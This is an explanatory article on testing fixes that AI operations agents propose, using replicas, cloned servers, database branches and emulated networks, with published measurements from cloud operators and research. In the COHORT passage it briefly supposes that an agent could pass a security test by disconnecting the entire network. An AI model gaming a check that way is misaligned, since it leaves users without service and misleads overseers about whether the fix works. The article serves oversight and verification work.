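# Testing AI-proposed fixes on a replica of the live system before they are applied

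## What does it mean to test an AI's fix on a replica first?

Replica testing is a precaution used in running large computer systems. When an AI agent proposes a repair to a server, database or network, the operators first apply it to an isolated copy of the system, called a replica or sometimes a shadow system. If the copy behaves as the agent predicted, they can then apply the repair to the live system, or production, which consists of the machines, software and data that serve real users. Otherwise, they reject it. Engineers tried their own changes on test machines long before AI agents existed, and much of the measured evidence about replicas comes from that older use.

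### What operations agents do now

An operations agent is a large language model with access to the monitoring and control tools of a computer system. When an alarm goes off, it reads logs (the record each program writes of what it does), metrics such as error rates and response times, and the list of recent changes. It uses these to form a hypothesis about what causes the fault or what change would improve the system. It then derives a candidate fix, which is a concrete change to code, configuration or hardware settings. Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026), whose *AURA* agents diagnose faults in streaming recommendations, deliberately use the phrase "root-cause hypothesis" because the agents produce explanations for engineers to check, and these explanations are not based on formal causal inference.

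*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all now offer agents for operating cloud systems. Microsoft runs its Azure SRE Agent on more than 3,000 internal services. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports a total of more than 1.5 million incidents, up to half of them resolved without a human. A few months earlier, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported that the agent had handled about 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months, so the best-suited services probably reach half, while the average is lower.

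Google has described its agent, AI Operator, in more detail in *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. The agent receives the alert, runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a cause and picks a mitigation, an action that stops the harm even if the underlying defect remains. A human engineer has to accept the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent acts alone in minor incidents. It then waits for a set time and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and tries something else. It has run on thousands of incidents.

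In that design, the fix first takes real effect on the live system. Google's tooling does require a dry run beforehand, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it. It also checks that the action belongs to an open incident and doesn't conflict with any other action. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. These are sensible checks on a plan. A replica also allows the plan to be carried out, and to fail, without affecting users.

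The figures above come from the companies that built the agents, and there is little other evidence. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which maps 1,794 studies of cloud, edge and AI-enabled systems, also finds such agents in production at several operators. But only 15.8 percent of the mapped studies whose level of evidence could be determined report evidence from production.

### The loop, followed through an invented case

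In this invented example, a shop's website runs on forty application servers, the machines that assemble its pages. All forty share one database that accepts at most 5,000 connections. Opening a connection takes time, so each server opens 50 when it starts, keeps them open, and reuses them for incoming requests. These 50 connections are the server's connection pool. One evening the pages start loading slowly and the monitoring system raises an alert.

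The agent finds log lines showing requests waiting for a free connection. It calculates that if each page holds a connection for 0.2 seconds, 50 connections can serve 50 / 0.2 = 250 pages a second. At the evening peak each server receives 300 requests a second, so its queue grows by 50 every second. The agent hypothesizes that the connection pool is too small and proposes raising it from 50 to 200, which would increase the limit to 1,000 pages a second.

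The hypothesis is only useful if some result could count against it, so the agent also has to commit to a prediction. With 200 connections, the waiting should vanish, page times should return to normal, and about 300 × 0.2 = 60 connections per server should be busy at any moment. If the pages are instead slow because the servers take too long to assemble them once the data has arrived, a larger pool will leave them about as slow as before.

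Next, someone has to build a replica or refresh an old one. In this case, the replica consists of one application server and one copy of the database, with the same hardware and settings as the live ones, including the limit of 5,000. It uses only one application server because that is much cheaper than using forty, and because the fault seems to be in each server's own pool. A replica's fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches the live system's in the respects that matter for the test.

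Before changing the pool, the operators reproduce the fault. They use a technique called replay, sending the replica the requests that one live server received during the slow evening, at the original pace. The replica's pages slow down too. If they had stayed fast, the test would have ended there, because the operators can't tell whether a fix works when the fault isn't present. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for infrastructure agents, includes this step in every trial. Before each attempt, it rebuilds the whole environment, including the injected fault, on the same class of physical server, so that leftovers from one attempt can't affect the next.

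Now the operators set the pool to 200 and replay the same requests. They also replay them on a second, unchanged replica with a pool of 50, called the baseline replica, to see what happens without the fix. The baseline slows down as before. On the changed replica, nothing waits, pages load at their normal speed, and about 60 connections are busy. All three predictions hold, so the candidate fix passes and the operators clear it for the live system. If it had failed, they would have rejected it and returned the result to the agent as new evidence. The replica has one application server and the live system has forty, so the outcome there is still uncertain.

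AI agents already run most of this loop in research. In *COHORT* (2026), they harden an emulated computer network against attack. For each candidate fix, the system restores the network to a saved snapshot and runs the attack. One agent then suggests a countermeasure, a second turns it into device commands, and a judge replays the attack to see whether it still works. Two final probes check that machines can still reach each other and the internet. Without those probes, an agent could pass the test by disconnecting the whole network. Any comparison on a replica similarly needs to measure what the fix might break as well as what it should repair.

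### What a replica is not

Engineers have many other ways to try out a change, and their names are easily confused. A unit-test sandbox is a closed space where a program runs alone against short scripted checks. AWS offers both this kind of testing and a kind much closer to testing on a replica. Its release review runs changed software in an isolated environment to confirm that it builds, starts and passes basic functional checks. A separate feature generates tests for the specific change and runs them in an environment the customer has set up to resemble production. From the release review, the shop would learn that 200 is a legal value for the pool and that the server starts with it.

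"Sandbox" can also mean an environment that confines the agent. Microsoft runs one version of its agent in a temporary, isolated session, and that version can only read and propose. The isolation protects the customer's data but doesn't test whether a proposed fix works. In Kim and colleagues' *AURA*, the sandbox is instead a clone of the recommender's source code. The system makes its changes in the clone, and a named engineer has to promote any change out of it.

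A replica here means a copy that starts from the live system's present state and holds one change at a time. A staging environment, by contrast, is a standing test system that many teams share, and it contains other people's unfinished changes. It also drifts, meaning that differences from the live system build up after the copy is made. AWS lists drifting test environments among the effects of the pressure that AI-written code puts on teams.

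Simulators, often sold as "digital twins", are the easiest to mistake for replicas. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for AI-proposed repairs. It represents each service of a test application with a stub, a small program that plays back the service's last five minutes of measurements. The simulator applies the repair to a stub, computes how the effects would spread to dependent services over 60 simulated seconds, and passes risky repairs to a person. A model's repairs degraded 25.6 percent of previously healthy services when they ran unchecked, and 5.2 percent with the full system in place, which added about eight seconds per action.

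That is a large improvement, but not all of it is due to the simulator. Restricting the model to a fixed menu of actions, with no simulation, had already reduced the damage to 14.2 percent, and the full system sent 35 percent of actions to humans. A more important limitation is that a stub contains none of the real software. In a simulated version of the shop, no server would run short of connections unless the simulator's builders had modeled connections. A replica runs the actual database, so it can fail in ways that nobody specified in advance.

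In shadow mode, a new component runs on live inputs beside the existing workflow, and people record its outputs without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk uses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor meant to catch fabricated content from an AI agent. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. Its developers fixed the rule the same day, and it raised no alarms for the next 26 days.

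This works for a component whose only effect is its output. Resizing a connection pool produces no output to discard, because it changes the live server directly. The nearest equivalent is mirrored traffic, where operators copy live requests to a replica as they arrive and discard the replica's responses.

A canary release, by contrast, exposes some users to the change. The operators apply it to a small part of the live system, perhaps two of the forty servers, and watch it, ready to roll back to the earlier state. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that manages such a release, turning a new feature up or down as it monitors the traffic.

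### Why an agent's fixes need it more than a person's

People's fixes need testing too, but an agent's need it more, partly because there are so many of them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe engineering organizations that aim to quadruple the number of code changes they produce, and Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the share of bad changes stays constant, quadrupling the number of changes also quadruples the number of bad ones. The number of reviewers has not quadrupled. As a result, according to AWS, people under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. These figures concern code in general rather than repairs to faults, but at least on the Anthropic team that built the on-call agent, the agent's fixes usually join the same queue, as code changes for the engineer on duty to review and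 merge.

They also come quickly. That agent posts its first evidence-based analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. AbdulAziz reports that the Azure App Service team at Microsoft cut its time to mitigation from an average of 40.5 hours, when people worked alone, to 3 minutes. Such speed helps users but leaves almost no time to reconsider a fix. The risk is greater because agents usually try something, read the error and try again, which is fine for writing code but dangerous on a live database. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed, in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, that agents experiment in a test account. What worked there would become an explicit program that could be checked before it runs on the real system.

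The hardest part for a reviewer is that a wrong explanation can read as well as a right one. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests models on reports of cloud incidents, including a fault in file uploads. The model correctly named the affected component but blamed a vague problem with a backend service, API or database. The true cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the device that spreads requests over servers. The answer still scored well because the scoring rewarded words it shared with the correct report, and a hurried human reader might well have rated it highly too.

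In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, described a case from live operations. His service saves intermediate results in a cache to avoid processing the same text twice. When it loses the cache, it has to reprocess many prompts at once, and the number of requests on his graphs roughly doubles when errors appear. Each time he asked Claude about such a graph, it diagnosed a shortage of capacity and recommended more servers, advice that a new colleague would have believed. He corrected Claude six or seven times. He said that a note in its standing instructions fixed that one confusion but not the other ninety-nine like it.

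Palcuie grants that people also confuse correlation with cause, and newer models may do better on his graphs. But the graph fits both explanations, so rereading it can't show which is right. An engineer might find out by holding incoming requests steady on a replica, deleting the cache, and seeing whether the errors come back. If they do, losing the cache is enough to cause them, even without a rise in demand.

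## How is a replica of a live system built?

To build the shop's replica, the operators had to do more than install the same programs on a second computer, because a live server's behaviour also depends on the contents of its memory and disks, its settings, its identity on the network, the other services it calls, and the requests it receives. Operators can copy some of these exactly, but they can only imitate or leave out others, such as an outside payment company. The kinds of replica in use today differ mainly in which parts they copy.

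### The parts of a running server

Memory matters because a server that has been running for weeks caches recently used data there and can answer many requests without reading the disk. A freshly started copy has empty caches, so it is slower for a while. If operators tested a good fix on that copy and compared it with the live server, they might blame the fix for the delay.

The disks hold the server's files and, on a database server, the data. A full copy of a large database can take hours to make and takes up as much space as the original, so most replicas use a shortcut called copy-on-write, explained below. The configuration includes the pool size of 50 and many other settings. Operators often keep these settings in files that a tool can use to set up a new machine, but the files can be out of date if someone has changed the live server by hand.

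A server's network identity consists of its addresses and the credentials that other machines accept from it. An exact copy would have the same address as the original and conflict with it, so the replica needs either a different address or a separate network.

The surrounding services and the workload come from outside the server. Operators can copy the services too, connect the replica to the real ones, or replace them with a program that plays back recorded responses. For the workload, they can replay old requests, as the shop did, or send the replica copies of new ones as they arrive.

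The copied parts also have to be consistent with each other. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent trying out different database layouts from a Python program with an open database connection. If the agent copies only the database, the Python program still holds details of the old layout in memory. Copying only the program sends the trial changes through the open connection to the original database. A correct copy includes both, captured at the same moment. For an agent that repairs live systems, copying only the program would be the worse mistake, because a test meant for the replica would alter real data.

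Common tools capture only part of a live system. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it separately from other programs on the machine. Restarting a container from its stored package restores the original files but loses whatever was in memory. CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running programs to disk, keeps the memory but is fragile when someone is using the program interactively. Virtual machines, which are whole computers simulated in software, preserve more, but Ang and colleagues consider them too slow and too large for an agent that makes many copies. Their tool, Checkpoint-lite, saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, while a container with CRIU took 8.84 seconds. Saving only the files takes Checkpoint-lite 66 milliseconds, however many there are.

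### Cloning a server while it runs

The most fully described method for copying a running server comes from *JustRunIt* (2009), which long predates today's AI agents. Zheng, Bianchini and colleagues built the system so that human administrators and automatic resource managers could test, for example, how a service would perform with more processor time. It involved no AI agent, but the same mechanism would work for testing many of an agent's candidate fixes.

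JustRunIt works in data centers where each server program runs in its own virtual machine. The software that controls the virtual machines can already move them between physical computers without shutting them down, which is called live migration. It copies a virtual machine's memory while the machine keeps running, then copies again whatever changed in the meantime, and repeats this until only a little is left to copy. Then it pauses the virtual machine for tens of milliseconds, copies the rest, starts the new copy and destroys the original.

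Zheng and colleagues changed the last step so that both machines keep running. The clone starts with the same programs running and the same data in its caches as the original had when it was paused, so a test can begin almost at once. Only the requests in progress at that moment fail on the clone, because its old connections no longer work.

Copying the disks in full would take far longer than the pause, so JustRunIt takes a copy-on-write snapshot of them during the pause instead. At first the clone and the original share every block of stored data. When either of them changes a block, the storage system keeps the old version for the other, so changes to one don't affect the other. If a disk holds 1,000 GB and the test changes 2 GB, the snapshot needs only about 2 GB of extra space. Taking the snapshot and connecting it to the clone adds less than a second.

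The clone's memory also contains the original's network address. JustRunIt gives the clone a different external address and rewrites the addresses on every message that enters or leaves it, so the programs inside don't need to be changed.

A web service usually has several tiers: web servers that receive requests, application servers that do the work, and databases. The servers within a tier normally have the same settings and get equal shares of the load, so JustRunIt clones one virtual machine per tier. A service with three tiers therefore needs only three physical machines for testing, however many servers it has. One machine is enough if the operators test the tiers in turn. DieCast instead copied every machine of a service onto a cluster a tenth of the size and slowed down the copies' clocks to compensate, which made each test take ten times as long.

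### How the clone gets its requests and answers

A cloned application server is idle until it receives requests, and it can't finish most of them without a database. JustRunIt supplies both with two small programs called proxies, which sit on either side of the server and pass messages along.

Suppose a shopper opens a page. The in-proxy, on the shoppers' side, passes the request to the live application server and keeps a copy. The live server queries the database, which takes 30 milliseconds to reply. The out-proxy, on the database side, records the query, the reply and the 30 milliseconds. Ten seconds later, the in-proxy sends its copy of the request to the clone. The clone issues the same query, and the out-proxy finds the recorded reply, waits 30 milliseconds and returns it. The in-proxy measures how long the clone takes to return the page, then discards the page.

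The clone's messages never reach the real database or a real user. The database took 30 milliseconds in both cases, so if the live server took 80 milliseconds for the whole page and the clone took 60, the difference comes from the application server. The ten-second delay ensures that the recorded reply exists by the time the clone requests it. Any delay works if it is longer than the service's slowest response plus the cloning time.

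This is mirrored traffic with a short delay. The workload is real, but operators can test a fix only while the fault is occurring. With replay, they can test the next morning if they also saved the server's state from the time of the recording. Otherwise, a recorded request might refer to a shopping basket that no longer exists. Zheng and colleagues planned a version with replay, in which operators could also repeat or remove recorded visits to change the mix of requests. The version they built can only vary the pace, for instance by sending requests faster than they arrived.

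The clone's query may differ slightly from the recorded one, for example because it contains the current time or a session identifier, a number the server generates to recognize a visitor. A search for an exact match would then fail, so the proxies use the message format to identify and ignore the fields that can vary. When two recorded queries differ only in such a field, the out-proxy sometimes picks the wrong one. This did no harm in the two services that Zheng and colleagues studied, an auction site and a bookstore, because the replies were equivalent and the clone's pages were not sent to anyone.

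The clone may also handle requests in a different order from the original. That is acceptable for web and application servers, where one visitor's requests don't depend on another's, but it could be a serious problem for a database. If two shoppers try to buy the last umbrella, the original may sell it to one and the clone to the other, and from then on the two databases hold different data. Zheng and colleagues designed a proxy that would force a database clone to apply changes in the original order, but they had not built it.

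This method can't handle services that send an unpredictable number of messages for each request, or that drop requests at random when busy, because the out-proxy can't pair the clone's messages with recorded ones. Zheng and colleagues had not come across such a service.

A more common obstacle for an agent's fixes is that JustRunIt can test new software only if the new version exchanges the same messages with its neighbours as the old one. Many fixes change those messages. If a fix rewrites a slow database query, there is no recorded answer to the new query. The same problem may arise if a fix retries a failed call.

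The shop's larger connection pool would meet the condition, since the servers would send the same queries, only sooner. But the recorded delays could be misleading, because more queries would reach the database at once, and if that slowed it down, the out-proxy would still reply after the old 30 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their clones can't show how one tier affects another. The shop's operators avoided this problem by giving their replica a copy of the database.

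### How well it worked

Zheng and colleagues ran the auction site on a cluster of 15 small servers and compared each clone with its original under the same load and the same share of a processor. For the web server at 500 requests a second, throughput differed by an average of 4 requests a second and response time by 1 millisecond. At 1,000 requests a second, the differences were 6 requests a second and 2 milliseconds. The application server's clone also closely matched its original. These are averages over runs of 200 seconds, so they don't show whether the clone reproduces the rare, very slow requests that often trigger an alarm.

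Copying the traffic slowed responses slightly for real users. The auction site handled as many requests with JustRunIt as without it, even close to its limit of 1,940 a second, and responses took less than 5 milliseconds longer. On the bookstore, the average response time rose from 18 to 22 milliseconds at a light load and from 90 to 100 at the heaviest. Every request passed through the proxies in these tests, but only about a quarter would in a service with four application servers.

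The researchers also let an automatic manager act on the results. It managed four copies of the auction site, each required to respond within 50 milliseconds on average. When they raised the load on one copy from 1,000 to 1,500 requests a second, that copy exceeded the limit. The manager spent three minutes testing that copy's application server with 60, 80 and 100 percent of a processor core, and found that 60 percent was enough. It added a safety margin, allocated 72 percent and moved some virtual machines to make room. Seven minutes into the experiment, all four copies were on course to meet the limit again. A perfectly accurate mathematical model would have been two minutes faster, but someone would have had to build it first and recalibrate it whenever the service changed.

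The programming effort was modest. The cloning took 42 new lines of code, the address translation took 244, and each proxy took between 800 and 1,500 on top of an existing open-source program. Most of the work went into the proxies because they have to interpret the protocol the servers use to communicate. One of the researchers then adapted them from the auction site to the bookstore in less than a day, without having seen the bookstore before. Zheng and colleagues largely accept that building all this takes about as much effort as building a good model of one service, but they argue that it can then be reused for others.

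They also expected that the system could check administrators' actions, as two earlier research systems had done by duplicating requests in a similar way. Checking administrators' actions is the closest precedent for checking an agent's actions.

### Branching a database

JustRunIt never copied a database, which is often the part that matters most for agents. Several companies now sell databases that can make a branch, a writable copy that shares all unchanged data with its parent. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, one of these companies, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. Making a full copy of the database for each branch would be far too expensive at that scale.

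*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways of making a branch. All use some form of copy-on-write, but at different levels. Xata and Tiger Data apply it to blocks of disk storage underneath an ordinary database, much as JustRunIt did. Neon uses the log in which a database records every change. A Neon branch marks a position in the log, shares everything before that position with its parent, and continues with its own log. Dolt stores the data as a tree of small pieces, each identified by a fingerprint of its contents. A new branch is just a new pointer to the top of the tree, and a change copies only the pieces on the path down to the changed row.

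The standard version of PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, can also make such copies, starting with version 18. It needs a suitable file system, and it has to cut off every connection to the original database while it makes the copy. During a shop's evening rush, that would mean an outage. The copy also has to stay within the same PostgreSQL installation, so a heavy test could slow down the live database.

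Ang and colleagues describe a use of branches close to what a repair agent needs. An error appears in the data, and one of the last 1,000 transactions must have caused it. The agent makes a branch from a moment when the data was still correct, replays the first 500 transactions on it and checks for the error. If the error is there, the agent discards the branch and tries the first 250 on a new one. By halving the range each time, it finds the transaction responsible with about ten branches, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The last branch then reproduces the fault, so the agent can test its fix on it.

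In the benchmark, each of these databases was fast at one thing and slow at another. Neon ran queries on a branch with almost no slowdown, but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, mainly because it starts a separate computer for each branch. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but reading from them became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system completed all five agent workloads within two hours.

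The workloads that the databases could not handle involve hundreds or thousands of branches, as when an agent explores a large tree of possible plans. Five of the six systems, including both PostgreSQL methods in the comparison, could run the search for a faulty transaction. Testing one candidate fix at a time requires only two branches, one for the fix and one for the baseline.

Slow reads matter more when the fix is meant to make the database faster. A query that takes 2 milliseconds on the live system might take 10 on a branch for reasons unrelated to the fix. A new Neon branch can also be slow at first because it has to reconstruct data from the log the first time that data is read. The operators should therefore compare the changed branch with an unchanged branch of the same age, not with the live database.

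### Emulating a network

The behaviour of a large network depends on thousands of routers and switches exchanging information about which destinations they can reach, so a clone of one device reveals little. Microsoft considered building a second physical network for tests but rejected the idea because of the expense and the question of where to put it. It built an emulator instead, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues described in *CrystalNet* (2017). An emulator runs the device makers' own software on ordinary computers, loads it with the live network's configuration, and connects the virtual devices in the same pattern as the real ones.

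*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google had little success with the seemingly simpler approach of calculating what the routers would do. Batfish, a well-known program that models routers, couldn't fully read any of the 1,500 Google router configurations it was given, because they used features it didn't support. In a test with just three routers, Batfish reported that one couldn't reach its neighbour. It had ignored a line that assigned an address, because it required another line to come first. The manufacturer's own software accepted the lines in either order, and the emulated routers could all reach each other.

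*Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how such differences between manufacturers cause failures at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Each route that a router announces carries a list of the networks it passes through. An engineer at ByteDance lengthened one of these lists by adding the number of ByteDance's own global network. Routers discard a route if their own network is on the list, because the route could send data in circles. Some manufacturers apply this check only to routes from other networks, while others also apply it to internal routes. One device accepted the lengthened route and passed it on, but the rest of the global network discarded it, so nobody could have found the problem by testing the changed device alone.

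The main decision in building a network replica is therefore how many devices to include. To save resources, CrystalNet calculates a safe boundary, inside which the emulated devices should behave as they do in the full network. Gao and colleagues checked this method against ByteDance's past incidents and estimated that it could miss about 60 percent of them. The method assumes that operators rarely remove or rewrite entries in those lists of networks, but ByteDance does so often. It also extends the emulation mainly upward, toward the devices that connect data centers, but many incidents involved devices lower down in two different data centers.

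ByteDance took a simpler approach. More than 90 percent of the incidents caused by changes had happened on core devices, which link data centers to each other and to the outside, so Crescent always includes all of them. Inside the data centers, where the layout and settings follow a standard pattern, it includes a sample of the devices. The replica covers less than 2 percent of the network, which is still thousands of devices, and runs on four servers, each with 128 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

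Starting such a replica takes about an hour, so ByteDance keeps several running. When an engineer wants to test a change on a device that isn't included, Crescent adds the device and its connections to an idle replica in about two minutes. Links between servers take longer to set up than links within one, so grouping connected virtual devices together on the four servers made the replica start 20 times faster than distributing them at random.

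Even when a replica runs the manufacturers' own software, its configuration isn't an exact copy of the live one. Virtual devices may name their ports differently, may not support certain encryption commands, and can't always send messages as large as real devices do. Crescent rewrites the live configuration to work on the virtual devices, and its developers have to extend the rewriting whenever a new kind of configuration appears. Crescent would not test a fix that involved a command removed during rewriting.

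Emulation has become much easier since CrystalNet because nearly all large manufacturers now offer their software in containers, and free tools can connect the containers. Krentsel and colleagues fitted 60 emulated routers on one rented machine with 32 virtual processors, and 1,000 on a cluster of 17 machines. They also copied a 30-device part of Google's network, with its real configurations and millions of recorded routes from each neighbouring network. The copy took 12 to 17 minutes to start. After each new configuration, its routers needed about 3 minutes to settle on their routes, so an agent could try several fixes within an hour.

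Crescent and the Google prototype serve human engineers, but researchers now use the same technique with agents. *NetConfArena* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents configure emulated networks. It used a language model to help write the tests, then ran every test against emulated devices before relying on it. Without that check, a test might contain the same misunderstanding of a network protocol as the agent's answer, and the wrong answer would pass. A company that lets one model write both the fix and the test on the replica runs the same risk.

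The network company Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom have built a system closer to everyday operations. In *Aether* (2026), Auge, Betts and colleagues describe five AI agents that work out what a proposed change might affect, write a test plan and carry it out on a "digital twin" of the network, which is regularly updated with measurements from the live network. A person makes the final decision. The design allows for emulation, but the first version uses models and simulation, so it doesn't yet run the device software itself. According to Auge and colleagues, models can cover the largest networks but are the least faithful, emulation is more faithful but needs far more computing power, and physical copies are the most faithful but cover the least.

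### Rebuilding from configuration files

Crescent starts from files that describe the live devices, and the same idea works for servers. Many operators keep a written description of their machines, software versions and settings, and use a tool that sets up everything in it. To build a replica, they run the tool again on empty machines. *InfraBench* gives each agent a clean environment this way. *NetArena* (2025), another benchmark, uses a small emulated cluster managed by Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many machines. It breaks the cluster's network settings on purpose, then repeatedly runs the agent's repair commands and reports to the agent which machines can reach each other, until the fault is gone.

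A rebuilt replica is clean and repeatable, and it never disturbs the live system, whereas cloning does so for tens of milliseconds. But it contains only what the files describe, so it lacks the contents of the live server's memory and any settings changed by hand, one of which could be causing the fault. The operators also have to supply the data, perhaps from a database branch. JustRunIt has a mode without cloning for testing new software versions, and Zheng and colleagues recommend longer tests in that mode so that the caches have time to fill.

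Companies that sell alternatives stress these weaknesses. One of them is MetalBear, which sells a tool called mirrord. Writing for the company in *Auto-Verifying Your AI-SRE's Fixes Against Your Real Cluster*, Bukchin (2026) argues that a separately built copy has its own credentials, so a fix could pass there and then fail on the live system because another service refuses the request. He adds that each attempt takes several minutes, which is too slow when an agent suggests ten fixes during an incident.

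### Copying one service and borrowing the rest

MetalBear's alternative is a partial replica. The agent's verification program applies the fix to a copy of one service's code and runs it outside the cluster. Mirrord connects the running copy to the cluster as if it were the live service. The copy receives the live service's settings, passwords, files and network identity, and its calls to the database or the payment service reach the real ones.

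Users still get the unchanged version. The verification program labels its own test requests, and mirrord diverts only those to the patched copy. The program runs the same test with and without the fix and compares the results. If the alarm was about slow pages, for example, the program checks that pages are now fast enough and that errors haven't increased.

According to Bukchin, the patched copy starts within seconds, and ten fixes can be tested in under five minutes. He gives no measurements of how often the verdicts are right. He argues that only the fix differs between the two runs, because both use the same real neighbours. During an incident, however, the neighbours may recover or get worse between runs. Running both versions at the same time, which mirrord allows, would make the comparison fairer.

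A partial replica has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a JustRunIt clone. It can test a rewritten database query because it uses the live database, but the query also takes effect there. One of Bukchin's examples is a fix for a fault that creates duplicate orders, tested by checking whether a repeated message produces one order instead of two. Unless the operators also redirect the service to a branch of the database, a successful test leaves a false order in the shop's real records. The method also can't test a change to the database itself, because customers are using the only copy.

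The kinds of replica can be combined, and the shop would probably need at least two: a cloned or rebuilt application server and a branch of the database. The table shows what each kind provides on its own.

| Kind of replica | What it copies | What it imitates | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned virtual machine (JustRunIt) | Memory, disks and settings of one server per tier, and live requests | Neighbouring tiers, with recorded replies and delays | Effects of one tier on another; JustRunIt also has no database clone |
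| Database branch (Neon, Dolt and others) | Stored data at one moment | Past activity, if operators replay transactions | The live server's memory, the application and outside services |
| Emulated network (CrystalNet, Crescent) | Device software, connections and most of the configuration | Device hardware and, with recorded routes, outside networks | Real traffic loads, hardware faults and devices outside the sample |
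| Rebuilt from configuration files | Software versions and recorded settings | Data and requests, with test data or replay | Memory and changes made by hand |
| Partial replica (mirrord) | One service's code, settings, files and identity | User requests, with labelled tests | Separation from the real database and other neighbours |

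## How closely must the hardware match?

A replica can hold an exact copy of the live system's software and data and still behave differently because it runs on another machine. In *TUNA*, Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025) found this with automatic tuners, programs that try many database settings and keep the fastest. They ran a tuner 30 times on rented virtual machines of one type, then moved each winning configuration to ten new machines of the same type. Thirteen of the 30 configurations were unstable, meaning fast on some machines and slow on others, and some lost more than 70 percent of their speed.

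The new machines were all working normally. The cause was the database's query planner, which estimates how long each way of answering a query will take and picks the quickest. For one query, two plans had almost the same estimate, but one actually took about a hundred times as long as the other. Tiny differences between machines were enough to change which plan it picked.

None of the measurements in this section come from AI agents' fixes, but an agent that tests a database setting on a single replica runs the same risk as the tuner.

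### Which parts can reverse a verdict

Processor models differ in the instructions they support. Suppose an agent replaces a compression routine with one that uses instructions that process many numbers at once. The fix could pass on a replica with a newer processor but slow down an older live server.

Two processors of the same model can also run different microcode, the low-level program inside the chip, which manufacturers update to correct flaws. Some security updates slow down every switch between a program and the operating system. A fix that replaces one large disk read with thousands of small ones needs many such switches, so it might pass on a replica with old microcode and fail on an updated live server. In *Taming Performance Variability*, Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues left out all data from after April 1, 2018, because the next day their test facility released system images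 with protections against Spectre and Meltdown, two such flaws.

Researchers measured 835 servers at CloudLab, which lends whole machines for research. One newer server model moved data through memory at 12 GB a second, while an older one reached 36. The newer servers had more memory, but some of their memory channels held two modules and others only one. When staff removed the extra modules from one server, its memory speed rose to the expected level. If an agent adds parallel workers to speed up a search through memory, the fix could work on a replica with evenly filled channels but achieve nothing on a live server with unevenly filled ones. Running one particular benchmark first could also triple the speed of later runs until the server restarted.

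The speed of a solid-state drive depends on what it has written before. At CloudLab, earlier tests still affected later ones after weeks and several restarts, even though the researchers ran a command to clear the drive's old data before each test. A fix that makes a database write to disk more often could therefore pass its test on a replica with a fresh drive but overload a worn drive in the live system.

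Network cards can take over some of the processor's work, such as cutting data into packets, and they differ in how much they do. A fix that combines small messages into larger ones might help with one card and make no difference with another.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, slow down when they near a power or temperature limit, and their firmware (built-in control software) decides when. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) studied AMD's MI300X, whose firmware adjusts the clock frequency about every millisecond. A language model's power demand can change within microseconds, so the GPU repeatedly overshoots its limit and then slows down. Managing these spikes better, for instance by capping the frequency, made the work 3 to 12 percent faster. An agent might propose such a cap, but it could look useless on a replica with different firmware or a workload that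 rarely causes spikes.

Cooling affects the same mechanism. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) found that hotter GPUs ran slower in an air-cooled cluster, while temperature made no difference in a water-cooled cluster with a newer GPU model. A fix that moves work onto fewer machines to save electricity could therefore pass on a water-cooled replica and then slow down an air-cooled live system. However, in two groups of air-cooled servers with the same processors, the group that ran about 10 degrees hotter was slightly faster, and the researchers don't know why.

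The effect of lowering a GPU's power limit is also hard to judge from a single device. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports notable differences between individual GPUs of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 models under various power limits.

### Machines of the same model

Choosing the same server model for the replica removes the largest hardware differences but not all of them. Ujeniya and colleagues tested whole clusters at a German computing center every two weeks. Across 992 identical servers, the speed of solving linear equations varied by up to 5 percent, while repeated runs on one server differed by less than 1 percent. Manufacturing leaves slight differences between chips, and a chip that needs more power for the same work reaches its power limit sooner and must run at a lower frequency.

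The same thing happens with GPUs, and several research groups have measured it. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) covered five large clusters, the biggest with 27,648 GPUs. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centers, and *GEM* (Wawdhane, Kumar and Das, 2026) covered 128 GPUs that were running a language model.

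| Source | Hardware | Work | Difference between machines of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 992 servers | Linear equations | Up to 5% |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 304 NVIDIA A100 GPUs | Matrix multiplication | Under 5% |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 160 NVIDIA A100 GPUs | Moving data through memory | Under 0.05% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Five GPU clusters | Matrix multiplication | 7–9%, with outliers up to 1.5 times slower than the median |
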